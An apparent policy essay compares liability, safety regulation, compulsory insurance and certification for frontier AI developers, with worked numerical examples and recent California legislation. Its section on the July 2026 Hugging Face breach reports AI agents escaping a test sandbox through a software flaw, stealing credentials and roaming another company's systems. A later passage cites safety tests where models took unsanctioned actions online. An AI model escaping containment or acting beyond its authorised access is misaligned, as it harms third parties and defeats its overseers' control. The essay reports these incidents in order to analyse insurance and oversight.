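In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. If it could instead require every useful precaution, it would not need liability to make companies careful.

Suppose half of all developers have models that could cause $100 billion of harm, and the other half have models that could cause $20 billion. A precaution that costs each developer $200 million reduces expected harm by $500 million at each of the more dangerous developers and by $100 million at each of the others. The average reduction is $300 million, so the regulator requires the precaution from all of them and wastes $100 million at each less dangerous developer. If the more dangerous developers could pay for the harm, the regulator could set a lower standard and rely on the threat of lawsuits to get them to do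 more.

Shavell gives a numerical example with much smaller sums. Each company could cause a different amount of harm, spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. The best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care, the right amount for a company that could cause $55,000 of harm. With liability, the best standard depends on how much the companies can pay and how likely victims are to sue:

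| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the first two cases, using both the standard and liability is better than using either alone. The standard makes the least dangerous companies take basic care, and liability makes the others do more. In the last case, liability adds nothing to safety because it is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires.

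A developer with $10 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm is probably in the same position as the companies in the last row, since their assets cover 60% of the largest possible harm and the developer's cover only 10%. For disasters on that scale, Shavell's model therefore supports regulation, and supports liability only if insurance raises the amount at stake. Liability would still be useful for smaller harms that the developer could afford to pay for. It would also give victims some compensation, which the model doesn't count as a benefit because it adds up costs regardless of who bears them.

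In an extension of the model, the regulator knows about part of the risk and the companies don't. The best standard is higher when the companies underestimate the danger. This could apply to AI if an intelligence agency knew but could not publish that a hostile group was planning to use a particular kind of model.

### Uncertainty about what a court will require

A government may need both safety rules and liability even if every company can pay damages and every victim sues. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach this conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by studying negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides it took too little care. In the working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) assume that the company doesn't know in advance how much care the court will demand. They expect this uncertainty to be greatest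 for new technologies, such as genetic engineering.

A company that is unsure how much testing a court will require may test too much or too little. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. They assume that the best level of testing is $20 million and that the court is equally likely to require more or less than that.

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if the court's standard is vague | Developer's cost if it is fairly clear |
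|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 44.4 | 30 |

With a vague standard, the developer's chance of losing in court barely depends on what it spends (52%, 50% and 48% in the three rows), so it spends only $10 million. With a fairly clear standard, the chance falls from 100% to 50% to zero as spending rises, so the developer spends $30 million, more than is useful, to be sure of avoiding liability.

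In this model, a minimum safety standard always makes the developer spend more, so it helps only when the developer would otherwise spend too little. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the minimum should usually be lower than the best level of care. In the vague case, suppose the law requires at least $10 million of testing. The developer knows that a court will demand more than that, and its chance of losing becomes 100%, 96% or 92%, depending on how much it spends. Its costs are now $60 million, $53.7 million and $57.7 million, so it chooses the lowest-cost option and spends $20 million, twice the legal minimum.

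This result depends on how the rule affects the developer's expectations about the court's standard. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the rule rules out any standard below the minimum and leaves the relative odds of higher standards unchanged. If courts instead treated the minimum as sufficient, the developer would stop at $10 million. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) also show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the original argument needs a further, mild assumption.

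The model leaves out bankruptcy. Kolstad and colleagues suggest using regulation alone when lawsuits have no chance of succeeding, for example when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but people suspect they could be catastrophic. Some fears about frontier AI fit that description.

### Mandatory tests for AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a single AI developer. The developer chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones, and a bigger departure makes the harm to others more uncertain. It can release the algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a small group first. The test reveals exactly how harmful the algorithm is, and the developer can then withdraw it.

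If the developer had to pay for all the harm its algorithm caused, it would make the best choices without regulation. If its liability can't exceed its revenue, it takes too much risk. Requiring government approval without liability also fails to produce the best choices, because an approved algorithm can still do some harm and the developer ignores that harm when it decides how novel the algorithm should be. Mandatory testing combined with capped liability comes close to the best result, provided testing is cheap.

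The combination works because the test removes all uncertainty. Suppose an algorithm would earn $5 billion and the test shows that it will cause $8 billion of harm. The developer would forfeit all its revenue, so it has no reason to release the algorithm. If the test instead shows a 10% chance of $80 billion of harm, the expected harm is still $8 billion, but the developer expects to forfeit only $500 million (10% of $5 billion), so it releases the algorithm. Real evaluations of dangerous capabilities are more like the second case, because they can show that a model could help with an attack but not whether anyone will carry one out.

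The same economists have since changed their main conclusion. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let some uncertainty remain after the test and assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks. Liability then fails even if the developer can pay in full. In the earlier example, a developer that believed the precaution would cut the chance of disaster only from 0.1% to 0.05% would expect the precaution to save it $50 million, and so would decline to take it.

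A tax set in advance could correct the developer's optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower their tax. In the new version, the best policy is for the regulator to decide how many people may use the algorithm during a test, and then approve or withdraw it based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing such a test.

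The 2026 version reverses the earlier result less than it seems to, because it takes the algorithm as already designed. It therefore can't show whether approval rules lead developers to build riskier algorithms, which was the earlier objection to approval. It also measures success by the regulator's beliefs about risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy would keep useful products off the market.

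### Compute limits and taxes

The 2023 version of the model also covers an algorithm that nobody can test before release or withdraw afterwards. In that case a limit on novelty is enough to achieve the best result. A compute cap is the closest practical equivalent, but it is a rough one because a model's size does not determine how novel it is.

Unlike liability, a tax on compute would not reward care, though it might reduce the amount of training. A developer taxed at 10% on a $1.05 billion training run would owe $105 million whether or not it took the precaution. *Position* (2026) compares taxes on FLOP and on tokens as measures of the work that AI displaces, but its objection to a FLOP tax also applies to safety. If better software halves the computation needed for the same output, the tax halves too, although the output may be just as dangerous.

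*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes taxes as both a way to correct harmful behaviour and a steady source of money for oversight, but warns that companies may game them or pass the burden to the wrong people. The money would help with any of the policies above, since regulators need staff and computing power to test models.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how computing power is divided between safety research, other research and customers. It takes the growth of total computing power as given, so it can't show how a cap or a liability rule would change the demand for chips. Showing that would require adding investment, construction times and customer revenue to the model.

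### Irreversible harm, unknown odds and rivals

All these models express harm as a sum of money, which works poorly for deaths. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines cases in which compensation can't fully make up for the loss and potential victims can change their exposure to the danger. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases and that adding regulation may be best, but even this model doesn't cover human extinction.

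Irreversibility also affects when to release an AI model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society learns about the risk of disaster over time, which gives it a reason to wait. In an economic model by Gans, society learns by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if society can reverse course. It can't fully do so once people have downloaded an AI model's weights.

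The worked example also relies on probabilities that nobody knows. If the precaution cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save society an expected $50 million, too little to justify spending $200 million. If it cut the chance from 5% to 2.5%, the expected saving would be $2.5 billion. No AI system has caused a $100 billion disaster, so neither regulators nor insurers can check these figures against past losses.

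Competition can also outweigh the incentive from insurance. The insured developer in the example gains $100 million by taking the precaution, but it would decline if the precaution delayed its model and lost it $150 million of profit to a rival. A rule that applied to both companies would remove the rival's advantage, unless the rival was in another country. The models of Shavell, Kolstad and Guerreiro have no competing developers, although Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Lian and Schaab of how international competition affects countries' incentives to regulate.

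## Mandatory insurance for frontier developers

A developer that could never pay for a disaster gains little by insuring against one, so it may not buy cover for catastrophic AI risk unless a law requires it. Cristian Trout has proposed such a law, modelled on the system that has covered American nuclear power stations since 1957. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but he wrote the proposal before joining.

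### The Price–Anderson Act

The Price–Anderson Act requires the owners of nuclear power stations to carry insurance for harm to the public. The Congressional Research Service (2025) and the nuclear regulator, the NRC, describe how the money builds up after an accident:

1. The station's own insurer pays the first $500 million.
2. All reactor owners then contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds $15.0 billion.
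3. Owners may have to pay a surcharge of 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Reactor owners pay their contributions only after an accident, and in instalments. In 2018 the yearly maximum was $19 million per reactor, a limit that could slow payments to victims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). No accident had exhausted the first layer of coverage by then, so the other layers had never been used.

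The Price-Anderson Act doesn't say where money above its liability limit would come from, and Congress would have to approve it. After a $50 billion nuclear accident, victims could count on only about $16 billion unless Congress approved more. Several AI proposals nevertheless describe the government as the top layer of the act's compensation system, such as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry report from AIUC and partners including Anthropic and OpenAI.

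The required cover depends partly on the reactor's size. The regulation, as published by eCFR, requires only $2.5 million for some reactors of one to ten megawatts. An AI law could similarly base a developer's required insurance on training compute, but Trout's proposal does not.

### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would create a special rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the kind of threat or the target. Suppose an attacker uses a model from Calder, the invented developer, to shut down a power grid and causes $30 billion of damage. Calder's liability would be:

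- strict, so victims would not have to show that Calder was careless, although Calder could still object that a claimant had caused the loss or failed to limit it
- exclusive, so victims could claim only from Calder, and not from its cloud provider or a company that built the model into a product
- limited, so Calder and its insurer would owe nothing above a cap.

Bankruptcy already caps what a developer can pay. Trout would set the legal cap on liability well above that level and make developers insure the difference, so the cap need not reward carelessness. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Anyone who thinks frontier development is moving too fast could see that as a reason for a higher cap.

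Exclusive liability keeps premiums down because it spares several insurers from reserving money for the same accident. It also removes a reason for other companies to be careful. A cloud provider that ignored warnings about a customer would owe the victims nothing, so a law that required providers to check their customers would need its own penalties.

Trout also expects compulsory insurance to correct overconfidence. If ten developers estimate the risk of disaster, the one with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on safety and move fastest. With insurance, that developer pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own. And because every developer must buy insurance, the insurer doesn't end up covering only the riskiest ones.

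### Three other designs

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the government would cover extreme ones. Under Price–Anderson, by contrast, the industry pool pays for large accidents. Stetler's plan therefore gives developers less reason to worry about a disaster at a competitor.

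Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. In the version that AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes, investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a high yearly return, and if a defined catastrophe occurs, their money goes to pay for the damage. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top:

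yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested

If five large developers paid $10 million a year each, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's payment would rise or fall with a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent safety evaluations. However, the reward for safety would be small at this scale. Calder would save $4 million a year if a better score cut its rate from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover.

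The bond's trigger is hard to design. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount, would allow faster payment but might have little to do with the harm. A trigger based on losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which model was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests that the money could go into escrow after a measurable event and stay there until a court confirms liability.

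The fourth design is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist (2026), proposes one that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Trout's earlier article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), explains that members would pay according to their risk and level of activity. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could make cover compulsory and push insurers to form a joint company that had to offer it. The nuclear industry uses both kinds of insurer.

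| | Limited strict liability | Three tiers | Catastrophe bonds | Developers' mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Nobody, unless regulators make it a licence condition | Nobody at first |
| Compute threshold | None | None named | None | None |
| Who pays first | Insurers, up to the cap | Private insurers, with an industry pool for recurring losses | Investors, up to the amount they put in | The mutual, from members' money |
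| Who pays for larger losses | Possibly the government, under a separate scheme | The government, as reinsurer | The developer while it can, then victims | The developer while it can, then victims |
| Testing | Inspections and risk modelling | Safety standards as a condition of eligibility | Independent evaluations and audits | The mutual's own standards and incident reviews |

None of the four specifies a test that a model must pass. Whoever provides the cover would choose the tests and could change them faster than a legislature could.

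### From a condition of cover to a halt

An insurer can influence a release at several points. Suppose a developer needs cover before it can offer its model to the public. The insurer could first have experts test the model by attacking it, and then agree to cover it only with certain filters switched on. It could charge more for an agent that acts without human approval than for a chatbot. During the year it could inspect the developer's systems, and refuse to pay a claim if the developer had broken the conditions. If the developer ignored its warnings, the insurer could withdraw the cover. Where the law requires insurance, the developer would then have to stop offering the model, even without an order from an official.

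To get insurance from AIUC, customers must meet a standard for AI agents that includes outside evaluations every quarter. This is the clearest existing example of combining evaluations with insurance, but the insurance is voluntary.

Members of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout describes a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the regulator that managers had ignored its warnings, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

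Withdrawing insurance works best if another party refuses to deal with the uninsured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, so in 2012 the United States and Europe could block most shipments by cutting off the insurance. A cloud provider could similarly refuse to rent chips to a developer whose policy had lapsed. This would enforce an insurance requirement through access to hardware, but none of the four designs includes it, and it would not affect developers with their own data centres.

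The law also limits how an insurer could use this power. Trout points out that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. To expel Calder for failing a safety standard, the mutual would need to have published the standard and applied it to everyone.

### Compute in premiums and conditions

Of these and related proposals, only one uses training compute to determine what a developer pays. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the whole industry pay for damage that the responsible developer can't afford to cover. Each company's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on compute, parameter count, AI revenue and similar figures. Strictly speaking, this is shared liability rather than insurance, although developers might form a mutual insurer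 to protect themselves from it.

Suppose a failed developer leaves $10 billion of damage unpaid, and the formula divides it among the remaining developers by compute alone. Calder has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its two remaining competitors 3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26, so Calder owes a fifth, or $2 billion. That is more than three times its yearly revenue, and paying it could bankrupt Calder too. Price–Anderson prevents one failure from causing others in this way by capping each reactor's contribution, but Friedman describes no such cap.

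None of these sources proposes a premium based on chip-hours, though it would be fairly simple. If Calder served customers with 50,000 chips all year, it would use 438 million chip-hours. At ten cents per chip-hour, the premium would be about $44 million, and it would double if Calder doubled its deployment. Trout argues that even crude premiums help if they follow a company's level of activity, which chip-hours measure well. But the premium would not reflect how dangerous the activity is, because a chip that translates menus would cost as much to insure as one that searches for software flaws.

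The blogger Reddy proposes that insurers assess the whole company, including its governance, monitoring and safeguards, instead of using a training-compute threshold. This approach suits a policy that covers everything a developer does. But insurers could still use compute as one factor in setting the premium, as car insurers can with distance driven.

These proposals also don't use hardware records to check whether a developer is complying with its policy. The closest precedent for such checks is cyber insurance. Trout reports that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through agreements with cloud providers that already hold much of the necessary information. An AI insurer could ask the same providers for a developer's chip-hours and for signed records of the software in use.

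### The market in late 2026

Ordinary business insurers are meanwhile preparing to cover less AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Many filings use standard forms that became available in January 2026. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the broader form excludes generative AI from cover for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation. The narrower form excludes it only from cover for advertising injury, so a company would still have cover if AI contributed to a physical accident.

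Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI. AIG says it has no plans to use its exclusion, and the broker Marsh told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step". The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Companies with such policies may not know whether they are covered until they make a claim.

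| Cover | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Armilla AI | $25 million per customer |
| Munich Re, for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| AIUC | $50 million per customer |
| OpenAI's own cover for emerging AI risks (October 2025) | $300 million |
| First layer for a nuclear power station | $500 million |
| Both insured layers for a nuclear accident, without the surcharge | $15.5 billion |

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, so a compulsory first layer about the size of the one for nuclear operators may be feasible. No developer could currently meet a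 requirement of $200 billion, so it would amount to a ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive could satisfy a badly written mandate without bringing in outside money or an independent inspector. Trout objects to captives for this reason, and a law based on his ideas would have to exclude them.

CSIS does not call for compulsory insurance. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, a working group of state and federal officials to review the exclusions, a federal backstop held in reserve, and licensed bodies to check AI systems. The research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed bodies. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market to develop without such help, as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that the cyber market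 took about 20 years to develop.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to contain them, reached the internet, stole credentials and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for most of four days. They did not touch customer data. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found no reported damage, but somebody still had to investigate and repair the systems.

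| Possible loss | Insurance that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's investigation, repairs and lost business | Its own cyber policy, if it had one | Whether an AI agent counts as an attacker |
| Compensation that OpenAI owes Hugging Face | OpenAI's liability insurance | Hugging Face must first show that OpenAI is liable |
| The $100 million of computing power Hugging Face requested for community defences | Probably none | A request is not a legal debt |
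| OpenAI's own investigation and interrupted work | Possibly its cyber policy | Nobody broke into OpenAI |

Hugging Face's claim on its own policy looks strongest, because an outsider entered its systems without permission. The wording could still cause trouble because, as Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* notes, insurers did not draft current policies with autonomous attackers in mind. OpenAI's position is less certain because insurance normally requires an accidental loss, the first criterion in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). An insurer might argue that OpenAI deliberately ran a hacking test without safeguards, and OpenAI could answer that it never intended the agents to leave the test environment.

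Under Trout's rule, Hugging Face might not have to prove carelessness. A Critical AI Occurrence includes an event that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, and a court might decide that agents loose on the internet fit that description. By contrast, if a catastrophe bond were triggered by an AI system gaining unauthorised access to computers, investors might lose their money over an incident that did little damage, unless the bond also required a court judgment.

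A mutual would probably have been most useful after the breach, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents and members could have compared what went wrong. Preventing the breach would have been harder. Mondaq recommends that underwriters ask who is accountable for an autonomous system and what limits its access, but OpenAI could have answered well without knowing about the flaw. An insurer might have done better to require test servers with no internet connection, and the data centre's network records could have shown whether OpenAI complied.

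### Setting prices without past losses

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and even ordinary AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

Trout replies that nuclear insurers had the same problem. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years. The insurers' figure was about right. AI is also easier to test than a reactor, because experts can attack a live model cheaply. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

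Such tests don't show how much damage would follow, and insurers can't always run them. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers couldn't properly assess models with restricted access, such as Claude Mythos. A compulsory scheme could solve the access problem by giving insurers a right to test any model they cover.

Officials could also ask insurers to estimate what they would have to pay after a hypothetical disaster. The US terrorism-insurance programme does this every year, using an attack that the Treasury describes in detail, according to an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers. The exercise can show an insurer that it has promised more than it can afford, although it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

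### Correlated losses and a small pool

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used AI model may lead 10,000 businesses to make claims on the same day. CSIS argues that this makes nuclear-style insurance a poor fit for AI, since nuclear insurance covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator.

Exclusive liability would reduce this problem for the largest disasters. If each of the 10,000 businesses owed $1 million to people harmed by the fault, their insurers could face $10 billion in claims spread across many policies. Under Trout's rule, those claims would go to the developer's insurer, which would know its maximum loss in advance. The businesses might still file thousands of claims under other policies for their own lost sales.

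A developers' pool has a different weakness in that it would have few members. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion by contributing $158 million each, but five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the same amount. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* envisages an industry pool in the low tens of billions, so the contributions could be even higher. An AI disaster might also cause AI companies' share prices to collapse just when the companies had to pay. Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry, but their investors might hold the same shares.

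Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks. He wants insurers involved because the prospect of a huge loss would make them study the danger and supervise their customers.

### Whether insurers would supervise well

Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers would make developers safer. In a study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked customers' security superficially and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout adds that some insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Withholding findings can make a lawsuit less likely to succeed, but it can also increase the risk of another breach.

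He thinks catastrophic cover would avoid much of this. Insurers would have to pool their money, so they wouldn't compete by lowering standards, and a customer required to buy insurance couldn't drop it to avoid a strict inspection. Strict liability would also give customers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. These are good reasons to expect closer supervision, but they rest mainly on the example of the nuclear industry, where a public regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down.

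A mutual would have to overcome the developers' interest in being lenient with each other. Five competitors could agree on standards they all already meet, and each might refuse to show the others its unreleased models. Trout relies on a board that no single member controls and, in his 2024 paper, on a constant threat of government regulation. The mutual would therefore work best alongside laws that some of its members might hope to avoid.

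### Losses beyond any insurer

An estimate that both Trout and Friedman cite puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion, 80 times Trout's $200 billion figure. For such losses, his companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on their risk and return the money to the industry as matched funding for safety research. This could reward precautions in advance, but the government would find the risk as hard to price as an insurer would.

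A promise of public money may lead companies to take less care, or buy less insurance, because they expect a rescue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this "charity hazard". Charity hazard requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. Frontier AI may come to meet both conditions. A formal backstop could then be better than an unspoken one, because the government could demand fees, security measures and disclosure before a disaster.

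If the government backs this insurance, it matters a lot who pays first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a federal backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this programme works as a subsidy in practice. CSIS prefers the approach of the Price–Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, under which the industry's own money must run out before the government pays, and would wait for better loss data before setting the amounts. If a disaster happened before then, Congress would have to decide on compensation afterwards, and developers would have paid nothing for the protection.

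## Certificates that reduce liability in exchange for outside testing

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for more of the harm they could cause. Dean Ball, the policy expert who criticised the June order against Anthropic, has instead proposed that developers who accept outside testing should be liable for less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) combines evaluations with liability, and hardware has no role in it. Ball argues from law, history and economics. At the time, he was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored a California bill with a similar design.

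### How the exchange would work

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private standards bodies, ideally several that compete for developers.
2. A developer that opts in chooses a body, meets its standards for safety and security, and has an audit every year.
3. While the developer is certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models can't sue it in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence.
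4. The developer loses this protection if the body withdraws its certificate, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Suppose an attacker uses a model from Calder, the invented developer, to shut down a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. If Calder is certified and was no more than ordinarily careless, the victims can sue only the attacker. But the protection doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models. If Calder's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, that company could still sue Calder.

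Ball would also accept weaker protection. Developers might be fully protected only when an incident causes less than, say, $500 million of damage. Above that amount, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. This presumption would help developers much less than full protection, because victims who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

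### Ball's objections to compute governance

Ball thinks the chip export controls have worked reasonably well, but that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. He also doubts that they can stop an adversary from training a single dangerous model, and cites DeepSeek's models as partial evidence. But a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, so its success may show that chips are getting past the controls rather than that a developer can do without those chips.

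Ball sees no sense in the United States denying chips to its own economy. Chips that inspected their own computations could in principle detect misuse of open-weight models, which developers can't monitor. But he considers such inspection a security vulnerability imposed by the government, and possibly a surveillance tool. He points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access legally required for police wiretaps.

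These objections are strong against chip bans and on-chip surveillance but weaker against simpler measures. Cloud providers already keep billing records, and using them to check a developer's claims requires no new back door. Ball rejects compute thresholds because many of them would have missed the first reasoning models, and he prefers to regulate companies. He does support one hardware policy, easier permits for data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

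### Ball's objections to lawsuits

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company. Liability depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and Ball argues that almost any human act is foreseeable to a company that sells intelligence. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball thinks an American harmed by the agent would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, regardless of who was to blame.

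The comparison with electricity is weak because a power company can't tell what its customers do with the current. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and, if it runs the model itself, can monitor users. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated. A voluntary certificate would leave developers that declined it without comparable regulation. And a developer that could foresee a harm isn't negligent if it took reasonable care.

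His concern about uncertainty is more persuasive. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards, one case at a time. With a certificate, companies wouldn't have to guess what courts will require, which is the problem Kolstad and colleagues modelled. But a government could also reduce that uncertainty by publishing a standard and still letting victims sue. In Shavell's model, this combination works better when companies can pay and victims are likely to sue. Under Ball's full protection, Calder would have much less reason to go beyond the standard.

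Ball also argues that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But unlike the vaccine programme, Ball's proposal doesn't give victims another source of compensation in place of lawsuits, so the victims of the grid attack would get nothing if the attacker had no money.

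### What survived in SB 813 and AB 1405

An early version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's weaker option. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's bill no longer included this presumption when the Senate passed it 31–7 on 27 January 2026, a vote recorded in FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

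The next version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise for every field that uses AI. In July, McNerney agreed to add a clause on how courts should treat audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A later version of the bill dropped the commission but kept that clause.

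SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, together with its companion, AB 1405. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

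Certified developers therefore get neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour. The clause may change little, because a judge could probably have considered such an audit without it. AB 1405 offers no legal protection either.

| Proposal or law | Position of the grid attack's victims if Calder is certified or audited |
|---|---|
| Ball's full protection | No tort claim against Calder unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
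| Ball's version with a $500 million limit | A claim is possible, perhaps with a presumption that Calder took reasonable care |
| SB 813, early version | A claim is possible, with the same presumption |
| SB 813, as enacted | An ordinary claim, with the audit as relevant evidence |
| AB 1405, as enacted | An ordinary claim |

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI controls required by California law must register with the state from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In their reports, auditors must describe any faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what they couldn't examine. If Calder had ignored a fault listed in the report, the report could help Calder's victims more than it helped Calder.

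In the spring, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). The scheme was enacted before SB 813, although McNerney's office calls that bill a "first-in-the-nation" framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

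### When the developer chooses its evaluator

An evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and other issuers could choose which agency rated their securities, so competing agencies were under pressure to give good ratings. A developer has even more reason to look for a lenient evaluator if a good result also protects it from lawsuits.

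The California laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, the fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work, and from assigning anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It also bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the developer, but only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year after the audit.

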